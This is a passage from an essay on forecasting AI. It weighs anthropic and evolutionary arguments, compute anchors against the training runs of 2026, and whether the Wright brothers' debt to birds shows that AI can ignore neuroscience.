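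Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind. If that kind is evolved intelligent beings, every one of them will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so our finding the same favours neither possibility. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours theories with more observers. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, easy evolution would become about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as hard evolution. That would rescue the argument from evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

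Those who reject the second assumption can look at when intelligence appeared. Suppose a thief has one hour to pick several locks, and we only hear about thieves who succeed. Even a lock that normally takes a million years to pick will have taken these thieves about as long as each of the other hard locks, and about that much time will be left at the end of the hour. The Earth has perhaps a billion years left before the sun makes it uninhabitable, so intelligence appeared after about four-fifths of the available time.

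If evolution needed *n* very unlikely steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. Among planets that succeed, the share that finish at least as early as Earth is therefore about 0.8 to the power *n*, which is 21% for seven steps and 1% for 20. This makes hundreds of such steps very unlikely, but it doesn't limit how improbable each step was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's timing as well as a step with odds of one in a hundred.

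### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution, in which separate lines of animals develop the same ability independently, gives better evidence about particular steps, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line that led to corvids, the family of crows and ravens, separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If complex learning and tool use needed extraordinary luck to evolve, we would not expect to find them in several distant branches.

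In slides on the same subject, Shulman says this leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between a crow's intelligence and a person's. Or the luck may have come earlier, in the nervous system that all these animals inherited from their common ancestor. Such an inheritance can matter. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

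If neurons were unlikely to evolve, that matters less for AI than for biology, because engineers already have artificial networks that learn. A hard step just before human intelligence would be a bigger problem, and octopuses and crows provide no evidence against one. Their brains may work in ways that can't be extended to human-level reasoning, much as a chess program can't be extended to other work. The lack of a second human-level species isn't strong evidence of a hard step either, because humans took over the role of dominant tool-user and helped eliminate their closest competitors. Convergent evolution is therefore evidence against hard steps in evolving the abilities that crows and octopuses share with us, but not against earlier or later ones.

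### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this whole approach, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain relies on a vast number of neurons working at once. A computer chip can carry out a billion steps one after another, which lets it do some tasks with far less computation in total.

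The amount of computing required also depends on how well people understand what they are building. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010. By his measure they did so in 2008, but nobody knew how to turn one into a human-level mind. Yudkowsky expected that new methods would likewise make estimates based on 2020 methods irrelevant.

Cotra's figure for evolution is mostly a soft upper limit, which partly answers Yudkowsky. She gave a probability of about 90% that this much computation, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020. A better method would reduce the computation needed, which is compatible with an upper limit. Yudkowsky replied that even an upper limit assumes the method can work at all. He guessed that if developers only enlarged the design behind GPT-3, it would stop improving at about the level he expected from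 GPT-4. The models of 2026 are far beyond that level, although developers have also added long written reasoning and much more reinforcement learning to the original method.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe another reply, which is that researchers tend to find better algorithms soon after they get more computing power. If so, computing power still determines how fast AI improves, even when the visible advance comes from a new method.

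Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that AI methods have not yet changed as much as Yudkowsky seemed to predict. But Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because someone would find better ones. Alexander thinks he was basically right about that.

### The training runs of 2026

Cotra's forecast centred on the early 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Tom Davidson's later version of her model with what had happened. Cotra and Davidson had expected growth in computing power and better algorithms together to make training about 3.6 times as effective each year, but the actual figure was 10.7. The largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% they had expected. Cotra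 had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said she had researched this part least. With the corrected rates, Davidson's version predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

This success is poor evidence for the biological estimates. Alexander finds that removing the extreme anchors and keeping only a middle one, based on the human brain, barely changes the forecast. The retrospectives corrected the rates of progress but hardly tested the 10⁴¹ figure.

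A comparison with actual training runs is more direct. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Companies seldom publish the figure for their newest models, but Alexander reports that the computation used in the largest runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate gives roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026. Because algorithms have also improved, a developer in 2020 would have needed about 10²⁹ FLOP to match a 2026 model.

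| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| **GPT-3, 2020** | 10²³ |
| **One human lifetime (Erdil)** | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| **Largest training runs, 2026 (extrapolated)** | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| **Lifetime anchor after adjustments (Cotra)** | 10²⁸ |
| **The 2026 runs, with 2020 algorithms** | 10²⁹ |
| **Evolution anchor (Cotra)** | 10⁴¹ |

The computation used to train GPT-3 was already within Erdil's range for a human lifetime, yet GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult. The models of 2026 have used roughly 20 to 2,000 lifetimes' worth of computation. They can prove famous theorems, but robots still can't do general housework, and AI has not yet transformed the economy on the scale Cotra had in mind. Erdil concludes that brains must have better algorithms for at least some tasks, because current AI systems use more data and at least as much computation. A lifetime's computation was too low a forecast for the methods of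 2020, but it has been a much better guide than evolution's total.

By Cotra's count, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equals about 20 seconds of evolution. The models learned from people's writing, so this doesn't prove that intelligence could have arisen from scratch with so little computation. Counting only a training run's computation also leaves out the experiments and earlier models that led to it, just as counting only a lifetime's computation leaves out the search that produced the brain. But even if that research took a thousand times as much computation as the largest run, it would equal only about five and a half hours of evolution.

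## Does the aeroplane show that AI can ignore biology?

Engineers who understood intelligence well enough would not have to rerun any part of evolution. People who expect AI to develop this way often cite the aeroplane. In their account, inventors failed for centuries by copying birds, and engineers succeeded when they stopped copying and studied how air behaves. They conclude that AI researchers do not need to study the brain.

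The aeroplane argument relies on a historical claim, which can be checked against letters and notes from the time, and on the assumption that intelligence resembles flight.

### The story as AI researchers tell it

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compare AI to flight in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. They write that artificial flight succeeded when engineers stopped imitating birds, used wind tunnels and learned about aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

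The comparison is much older than their book. In 1968 the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes wrote that engineers who looked to animals for ideas had usually been misled, and gave flapping machines as his example (quoted on AZ Quotes). *Artificial Intelligence* (1987), a reply to the philosopher John Searle, proposed that AI should look for laws of intelligence that apply to both people and machines, as the laws of aerodynamics apply to anything that flies.

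David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast two ways to study flight. One is to dissect birds, bats and insects, and perhaps conclude that flying requires flapping wings covered with feathers or a membrane. The other is to look for the principles of flight and build machines to test them, even if the machines resemble animals only in being able to fly. The second method produced aeroplanes and aerodynamics, and Poole and Mackworth think AI works in the same way.

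The fullest version of the aeroplane analogy is in Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. They object to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and compare it with judging an aircraft by whether it could pass for a bird. They concede that copying birds made sense at first, because nobody knew which features mattered, and even the beak might have been needed for stability. But they think progress came only when the Wright brothers split the problem into power, lift and control and solved each by any means that worked. In their analogy, psychology corresponds to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering and computer science to aerodynamic theory.

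### Cayley's rook and Lilienthal's storks

By 1799, George Cayley understood that lift has to balance weight and that thrust has to overcome drag, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *George Cayley*. In 1809, his *On Aerial Navigation* reduced the problem of flight to making a surface support a weight by applying power to the resistance of the air. It does not matter what pulls the surface forwards, so the wings don't have to flap. Every aeroplane relies on this separation of lift from propulsion.

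Cayley developed his ideas about flight by studying birds. His analysis begins with a large bird that skims along without moving its wings. He had weighed and measured many species, and chose the rook as his example because it has about one square foot of wing for each pound of weight. It skims at about 34.5 feet per second. Experiments by the French Academy on flat surfaces implied that a flat wing tilted at six degrees would need about 37 feet per second to carry the same load. The rook flew slower than this, and Cayley was convinced that its wings were also tilted much less. He suspected that the curve of its wings supplied the extra lift.

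He then used the rook's figures to design a machine. A man and craft weighing 200 pounds together would need 200 square feet of cloth, held at six degrees and moving at 35 feet per second. Pulling it along would take a force of 200 × sin 6°, or about 21 pounds. He thought a light engine could eventually supply this, but he had not ruled out muscle power. He believed reports that Jakob Degen, a Viennese watchmaker, had risen into the air on mechanical wings, though a balloon had carried most of Degen's weight.

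Hayes and Ford write that engineers did not discover the aerofoil, the curved cross-section of a wing, in nature, because birds' wings are too complicated to suggest it. Cayley's essay contradicts them, and so does the work of the German engineer Otto Lilienthal. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) describes how Lilienthal studied the wings of birds, especially storks, built replicas and measured their lift. He spent nearly 20 years on these experiments before he published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* and began flying gliders.

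### The Wrights and the buzzards

In a recollection published with his *How We Made the First Flight*, Orville Wright said that a book on ornithology had aroused the brothers' interest in flight in 1899, and that they could see nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale. They took birds as proof that flight was possible, without assuming that people would fly as well. In a letter to the Smithsonian Institution that year, reprinted in *In Their Own Words*, Wilbur called birds the world's best-trained gymnasts and acknowledged that man might never equal them.

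Birds also gave Wilbur an idea about control. Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by shifting his body, and died in a crash in 1896. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that birds seemed to have a stronger method (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). A buzzard tipped over by a gust twisted one wingtip up and the other down, became "an animated windmill" and rolled level again. Wilbur planned to use the same principle in a glider.

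*The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) recounts that Wilbur Wright was idly twisting the cardboard box from a bicycle inner tube when he realised that a pair of wings, one above the other, could twist the same way without losing their stiffness. The Wrights called this wing warping.

Orville later played down the birds' contribution, saying he could think of nothing original that he and Wilbur had learned from them. He compared studying birds to learning "the secret of magic from a magician", because once you know the trick, you notice things you could not see before. Similarly, Smithsonian Magazine (2020) says the brothers used vultures to confirm an idea they already had.

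Wilbur's letter is the better evidence, because he wrote it before their first full-sized glider flew. Orville made his remark years later, when lawsuits over their patent had made the origin of wing warping a sensitive subject. Callander notes that Wilbur had also read a description of birds' wings by the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, so he may have known what to look for. Even if he did, the idea would still have come from someone's study of birds. Orville's remark is fairer as a description of how hard it is to learn from watching, since plenty of people had watched buzzards without noticing how they balanced.

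The Wright brothers stayed interested in birds after they started building aircraft. The Shapell Manuscript Foundation quotes a letter in which Orville describes watching buzzards, hawks and eagles soar every day at Kitty Hawk, where the brothers tested their gliders. In January 1905, over a year after the first powered flight, Wilbur was still trying to work out how much power a bird uses, starting from Cayley's calculation for a crow (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1905).

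### Measuring wings again

The gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than the Wrights had calculated. Engineers of the time used the formula

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is the pressure of a one-mile-per-hour wind on one square foot of flat surface facing it. The usual value of *k*, from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, was 0.005 pounds, but the Wrights eventually settled on about 0.0033. Using Smeaton's figure, they had expected about 50% more lift than they got, so a glider designed to fly in a 20-mile-per-hour wind needed a wind of about 24 (20 × √1.5). Cayley's own measurements imply a *k* of 0.0039, so he was much closer to the right value in 1809.

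In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel. They report in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they measured nearly 50 surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5, about 900 measurements in all. They also tested how wings affect each other when one is above or behind another. The results largely supported Lilienthal's figures for the wing he had measured, though the Wrights had applied them to wings of different proportions. Lilienthal's data, which were derived from birds, were more reliable than the engineers' value for *k*.

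The Wright brothers had no usable model for propellers. They hoped to adapt the theory of ships' propellers, but found that marine engineers had only rules of thumb. After months of argument, they decided to treat a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral, and designed theirs from their own tables. Their propeller turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier designers had achieved.

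| Part of the Wrights' aeroplane | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| **Fixed, curved wings** | Birds, through Cayley and Lilienthal |
| **Twisting the wings to balance** | Buzzards, by Wilbur's account in 1900 |
| **Exact shape of the wings** | The wind tunnel |
| **Propellers** | Calculation from the wind-tunnel tables |
| **Movable vertical rudder** | Trials with gliders, which slewed sideways without it |
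| **Petrol engine** | Other machines |

Wilbur Wright thought nobody could learn to fly just by watching. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture, he compared learning to fly to learning to ride a difficult horse. A rider can sit on a fence and watch the horse, which is safer, but most good riders learn by getting on. He had calculated that Lilienthal spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides in two months of 1902.

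The popular account is right that the aeroplane did without flapping and feathers, but it is wrong about the wings and controls, which drew partly on birds. The Wrights took a few ideas from birds, tested them on machines, and looked elsewhere when birds were no help.

### Where birds misled designers

Flapping was a bad idea for a machine that could carry a person, partly because of size. A bird twice as long as another of the same shape has four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so it must fly √2 times as fast. Drag rises in proportion to weight, and power is drag times speed, so the larger bird needs about 11 times as much power (8 × √2) but has only eight times as much muscle. The heaviest birds that can fly weigh about 20 kg. As boys, the Wrights had the same problem with toy helicopters, which flew worse the larger they made them.

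*An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, by J. S. Harris in *Invention & Technology*, also attributes several later mistakes to copying birds. Early designers left out the vertical tail because birds don't have one, although a bird can adjust its wings, body and tail in ways that a rigid aircraft cannot. They also used thin, hollowed wings like a bird's until near the end of the First World War. A thin wing has no room for a strong internal beam, so it needs external struts and wires, which add drag. Harris also attributes wheels under the tail and wings at the top of the body to copying birds, but these had practical advantages, so it is hard to tell whether designers were copying.

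Early aeroplane designers copied the thin wings of birds, but they also tested their designs. They used small models in slow wind tunnels, where thin wings do perform best. Air is slightly sticky, which affects a small, slow wing more than a large, fast one. When German engineers later tested wings under conditions closer to real flight, thicker ones did better. The earlier designers had missed this because their models were nearly the size of birds.

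John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird*, says that trying to copy birds kept people on the ground for a long time because birds were too complicated to copy, at least with the technology available. He allowed that engineers might manage it one day, and they have since done so on a small scale. In 2011 the German company Festo flew a robot gull that flapped its wings, and the American company AeroVironment flew a robot hummingbird.

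### Is an aeroplane better than a bird?

The answer depends on what we measure. The figures for birds are approximate.

| | Bird | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **Top speed in level flight** | 110 km/h (common swift) | 3,530 km/h (SR-71 spy plane) |
| **Load** | 2 kg (bald eagle) | 135,000 kg (Boeing 747-8 freighter) |
| **Energy to move each kilogram of total weight 1 km** | 1.9 kJ (bar-tailed godwit) | 1.3 kJ (long-haul airliner) |
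| **Fastest roll** | 5,000 degrees per second (barn swallow) | 720 degrees per second (A-4 Skyhawk jet) |
| **Space needed to land** | A branch | A runway of about 2 km (airliner) |

The energy figures are rough calculations. In level flight, an aircraft's drag is its weight divided by its ratio of lift to drag. Its cost of transport, the measure already used for runners, is therefore

cost of transport = 1 ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency)

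where efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that pushes the aircraft forwards. A modern airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20 and an efficiency of about 38%, which gives a cost of transport of 0.13. For the godwit, a wading bird, suppose that it sets off weighing 500 grams and burns 230 grams of fat over 12,000 km. Fat holds about 39 megajoules per kilogram, so the bird uses about 750 joules per kilometre, and its average weight on the way is 385 grams.

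By this measure the airliner does better, but most of the weight it moves is its own. If passengers and luggage make up an eighth of the total, it uses about 10 kJ per kilometre for each kilogram of them. The godwit only has to move its own body, which takes 1.9 kJ per kilogram per kilometre. In 2022 a five-month-old godwit flew 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania without landing.

Size explains part of the difference in manoeuvrability, since small objects are easier to spin than large ones. Some racing drones can roll at more than 1,000 degrees per second. Design also matters. In the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*, the biologist Dial, who filmed birds in wind tunnels, says that birds turn faster than aeroplanes partly because they tilt the entire wing, while an aeroplane moves only a flap.

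Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch. In 2021 engineers at Stanford went back to copying a bird for this task, which birds do and aircraft don't. They gave a small drone a pair of legs modelled on a falcon's, and it perched on branches and caught objects in the air.

The writer Alexey Guzey used such comparisons in a 2022 satire on people who dismiss AI. Its narrator refuses to be impressed by aircraft because no plane has caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, like a cuckoo chick. The narrator concludes that "bird jobs" such as carrying messages are safe for decades. (The narrator also asserts that birds use orders of magnitude less energy than planes to lift the same weight, which the godwit contradicts. Guzey warns that GPT-3 wrote parts of the essay and may have got facts wrong.)

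The joke works because aircraft transformed war, trade and travel without doing any of these things. A list of what animals still do better is poor evidence that a machine doesn't matter. But hardly anyone wants a plane that throws goats off cliffs, whereas many people want a machine that can do a nurse's or a plumber's work. If the goal is to replace people at their jobs, it includes the tasks that people still do better. Machines have taken over only some of the jobs that birds did for people. The telegraph, radio and aircraft replaced messenger pigeons, but some airports still use falcons to keep other birds off the runway.

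### From flight to intelligence

Written out as premises, the argument that AI can ignore biology goes like this:

1. Engineers achieved flight when they stopped imitating birds.
2. They could stop because they had found principles that apply to any wing.
3. Intelligence also follows principles that apply to any thinking system, whatever it is made of.
4. AI researchers have found these principles, or can find them without studying brains.

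The history supports only a weaker version of the opening claim, in which engineers stopped copying the whole bird but kept the parts that passed their tests. That version does not imply that AI can ignore biology. An AI researcher who followed the Wrights' example would read some neuroscience, take a few ideas from it and measure everything else.

In 2008, Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the Wrights, arguing that a machine doesn't work just because it resembles something that works. Flapping machines looked like birds but didn't fly, while the Wrights' calculations of lift would have been correct even if birds had never existed. He thought that neural networks' resemblance to brains was a bad argument for them for the same reason. He considered the resemblance superficial and thought the brain's abilities might come entirely from the selection that shaped it, rather than from its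 being made of neurons.

Yudkowsky was right that a resemblance proves nothing, but it can still suggest what to try. Wilbur got the idea of warping a glider's wings for balance from buzzards, which twist theirs, but he tested it on a kite before believing it would work. Neural networks have since become the basis of nearly all leading AI, so their resemblance to brains suggested a good method even though it was a weak argument for it. Yudkowsky's warning also applies to the aeroplane analogy, because intelligence may need something brains have even though flight didn't need feathers.

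Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* tells a parable about flight. Researchers from the 1890s travel in time to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. They return home convinced that artificial flight is possible and start building reclining seats and double-glazed windows. They make the seats of solid steel because they conclude from the size of the aircraft that weight doesn't matter. A few of them, whom Brooks compares to neural-network researchers, saw an engine with its cover off and are preoccupied with it.

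Brooks meant the cabin to represent the conscious reasoning that people notice in themselves and that AI researchers of the time were trying to reproduce. His travellers fail because they copy what is easiest to see. He was not telling AI to ignore biology, since he wanted to start with robots as simple as insects. The travellers who had glimpsed the engine had the most useful memory, though a glimpse would not have taught them how to build one.

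### Is there an aerodynamics of intelligence?

The Wrights could predict roughly how well a propeller would work from its design on paper, but AI developers have no theory that lets them predict a new system's abilities from its design.

Hayes and Ford's candidate is computer science, whose theory of computation applies to both brains and machines. But that theory mostly covers what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, so it gives AI developers little help, just as Newton's laws of motion give little help in choosing the shape of a wing. Another candidate is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and its definition does not give engineers a way to approximate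 it well.

Scaling laws are more practical. They predict a language model's average error, but not how low that error must be before the model can write working programs or prove theorems.

However, the Wrights didn't have a theory of lift either. Between 1902 and 1906, mathematicians such as Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky worked out how a wing's lift depends on the circulation of air around it, and Ludwig Prandtl extended the theory to whole wings during the First World War. When the brothers flew in 1903, they had tables of measurements and a sound idea of which quantities to measure. Scaling laws are a lot like those tables. If the comparison with flight is fair, AI can get a long way without a full theory, and the success of language models suggests that it has.

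In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written 117 years after the Wrights' first flight, Brooks again used flight, this time to argue that deep learning would not reach human-level intelligence. He compared deep learning to the first engines light enough for powered flight. He expected it to transform the world, as aeroplanes had, but he likened reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to an aeroplane would take anyone there, because the trip needs something like a rocket, which works on different principles.

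Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. Russell and Norvig use the aeroplane to argue that AI is on the right course, and Brooks uses it to argue that AI isn't. The same history can support both conclusions because it doesn't show how far away human-level intelligence is. Since Brooks wrote, systems based on deep learning have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which makes it less plausible that the hardest human reasoning is beyond their reach, though housework is still a better example for his argument.

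### Copying a mechanism or using a principle

Wing warping soon disappeared from aeroplanes. The French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie feared that twisting would weaken the wings, so he kept them rigid and added small movable surfaces, now called ailerons. Harris says this advance required designers to reject the bird as a model. Designers did reject the bird's mechanism, but they kept its principle, since ailerons, like the buzzard's wingtips, increase the lift on one side and reduce it on the other.

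A lot of money depended on the difference between a mechanism and the principle behind it when the Wrights sued the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss for using ailerons. Curtiss replied that they could patent their way of twisting a wing but not the principle. In 1914 a federal appeals court upheld the Wrights' patent.

AI has borrowed principles from biology in much the same way. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, and the units in today's networks descend from it. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar design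 by gradient descent in 1989, and it became the convolutional network. These networks use the same detector across the whole image, which the brain has no known way to do because each part of the cortex has its own synapses.

Reinforcement learning borrowed from psychology and later repaid the loan. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, partly from models of how animals learn to expect rewards. In its simplest form, the learner corrects its predictions by

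error = reward received + reward now expected − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a monkey learns that a light means juice is coming. At first the juice is a surprise, so it causes a positive error. After training, the light causes the positive error and the juice causes none. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern, firing more when the error is positive and less when it is negative. A principle that engineers had written down explained part of the brain, much as Hayes and Ford say aerofoil theory helps people understand a gull's wing.

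These cases support the claim that some principles of learning apply to both animals and machines. They also count against the claim that AI researchers found such principles without studying animals. Engineers might still have invented all of these methods without biology, as they did backpropagation, but there is no way to test this.

### The NeuroAI proposal and the Bitter Lesson

In 2023 Zador and many colleagues, including LeCun and Marblestone, called for much more investment in "NeuroAI", research that combines neuroscience with AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal must deal with the physical world as well as a real one does. A virtual beaver might have to build a dam, and a virtual squirrel might have to jump between trees. Researchers could start with worms and flies and work up to more complex animals, many of which share the same basic circuits.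 The group also wanted shared virtual worlds for these tests and more scientists trained in both fields.

They based part of their case on energy, putting the electricity used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses 5.3 megawatt-hours, so the training used about as much energy as 190 brains do in that time. The brain is far more efficient by this measure, but the measure leaves out that millions of people can use one trained model, while every new brain has to learn from the start.

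Zador answered the aeroplane analogy in 2019. Planes beat birds at speed, height and cargo, but they can't catch fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He thought that people use "general intelligence" to mean the particular set of things humans can do, so a machine that does them all will need the same design principles. But similar goals don't necessarily require similar principles. A drone with rotors can hover over a flower like a hummingbird. Shared goals are still a good reason to study how the animal does it, and the engineers with the falcon-legged drone gained from doing so.

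Sutton reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. He argued that over 70 years, researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and general methods that used growing computing power did better. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search rather than on how chess players think. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods he thought would keep improving with more computation.

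The history of image recognition supports him. In 2020, researchers at Google compared convolutional networks, whose design was inspired by the visual cortex, with vision transformers, which lack that design. The convolutional networks performed better when trained on 1.3 million images, but the transformers performed better when trained on 300 million. Aircraft designers had similarly found that thin wings worked best at the scale of their early tests but not on full-size aircraft. The design of transformers draws very little on neuroscience, yet language models based on them are more capable than any system built to imitate the brain in detail.

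But Sutton's lesson is mainly about knowledge, and neuroscientists often offer AI a method of learning. His own temporal-difference learning came partly from research on animals, and it is the kind of general method he recommends. He also does not regard language models as a clear success for his view, because they depend so heavily on text written by people. He told Patel in 2025 that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy, who disagrees with him about language models, has called them "ghosts" rather than animals, and suggested that ghosts might be to animals as planes are to birds.

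The lesson also depends on data and computation continuing to get cheaper. Where they do, as with text and board games, biological detail has added little. Copying an animal's design is more likely to be worth the effort where training data is hard to collect. This is the case for robots, which are still worse than animals at moving over rough ground. Even there, the design has to pass the test the Wrights set for their wings, and the artificial rhythm generator that Bohlinger and colleagues modelled on the spinal cord passed it only in part.
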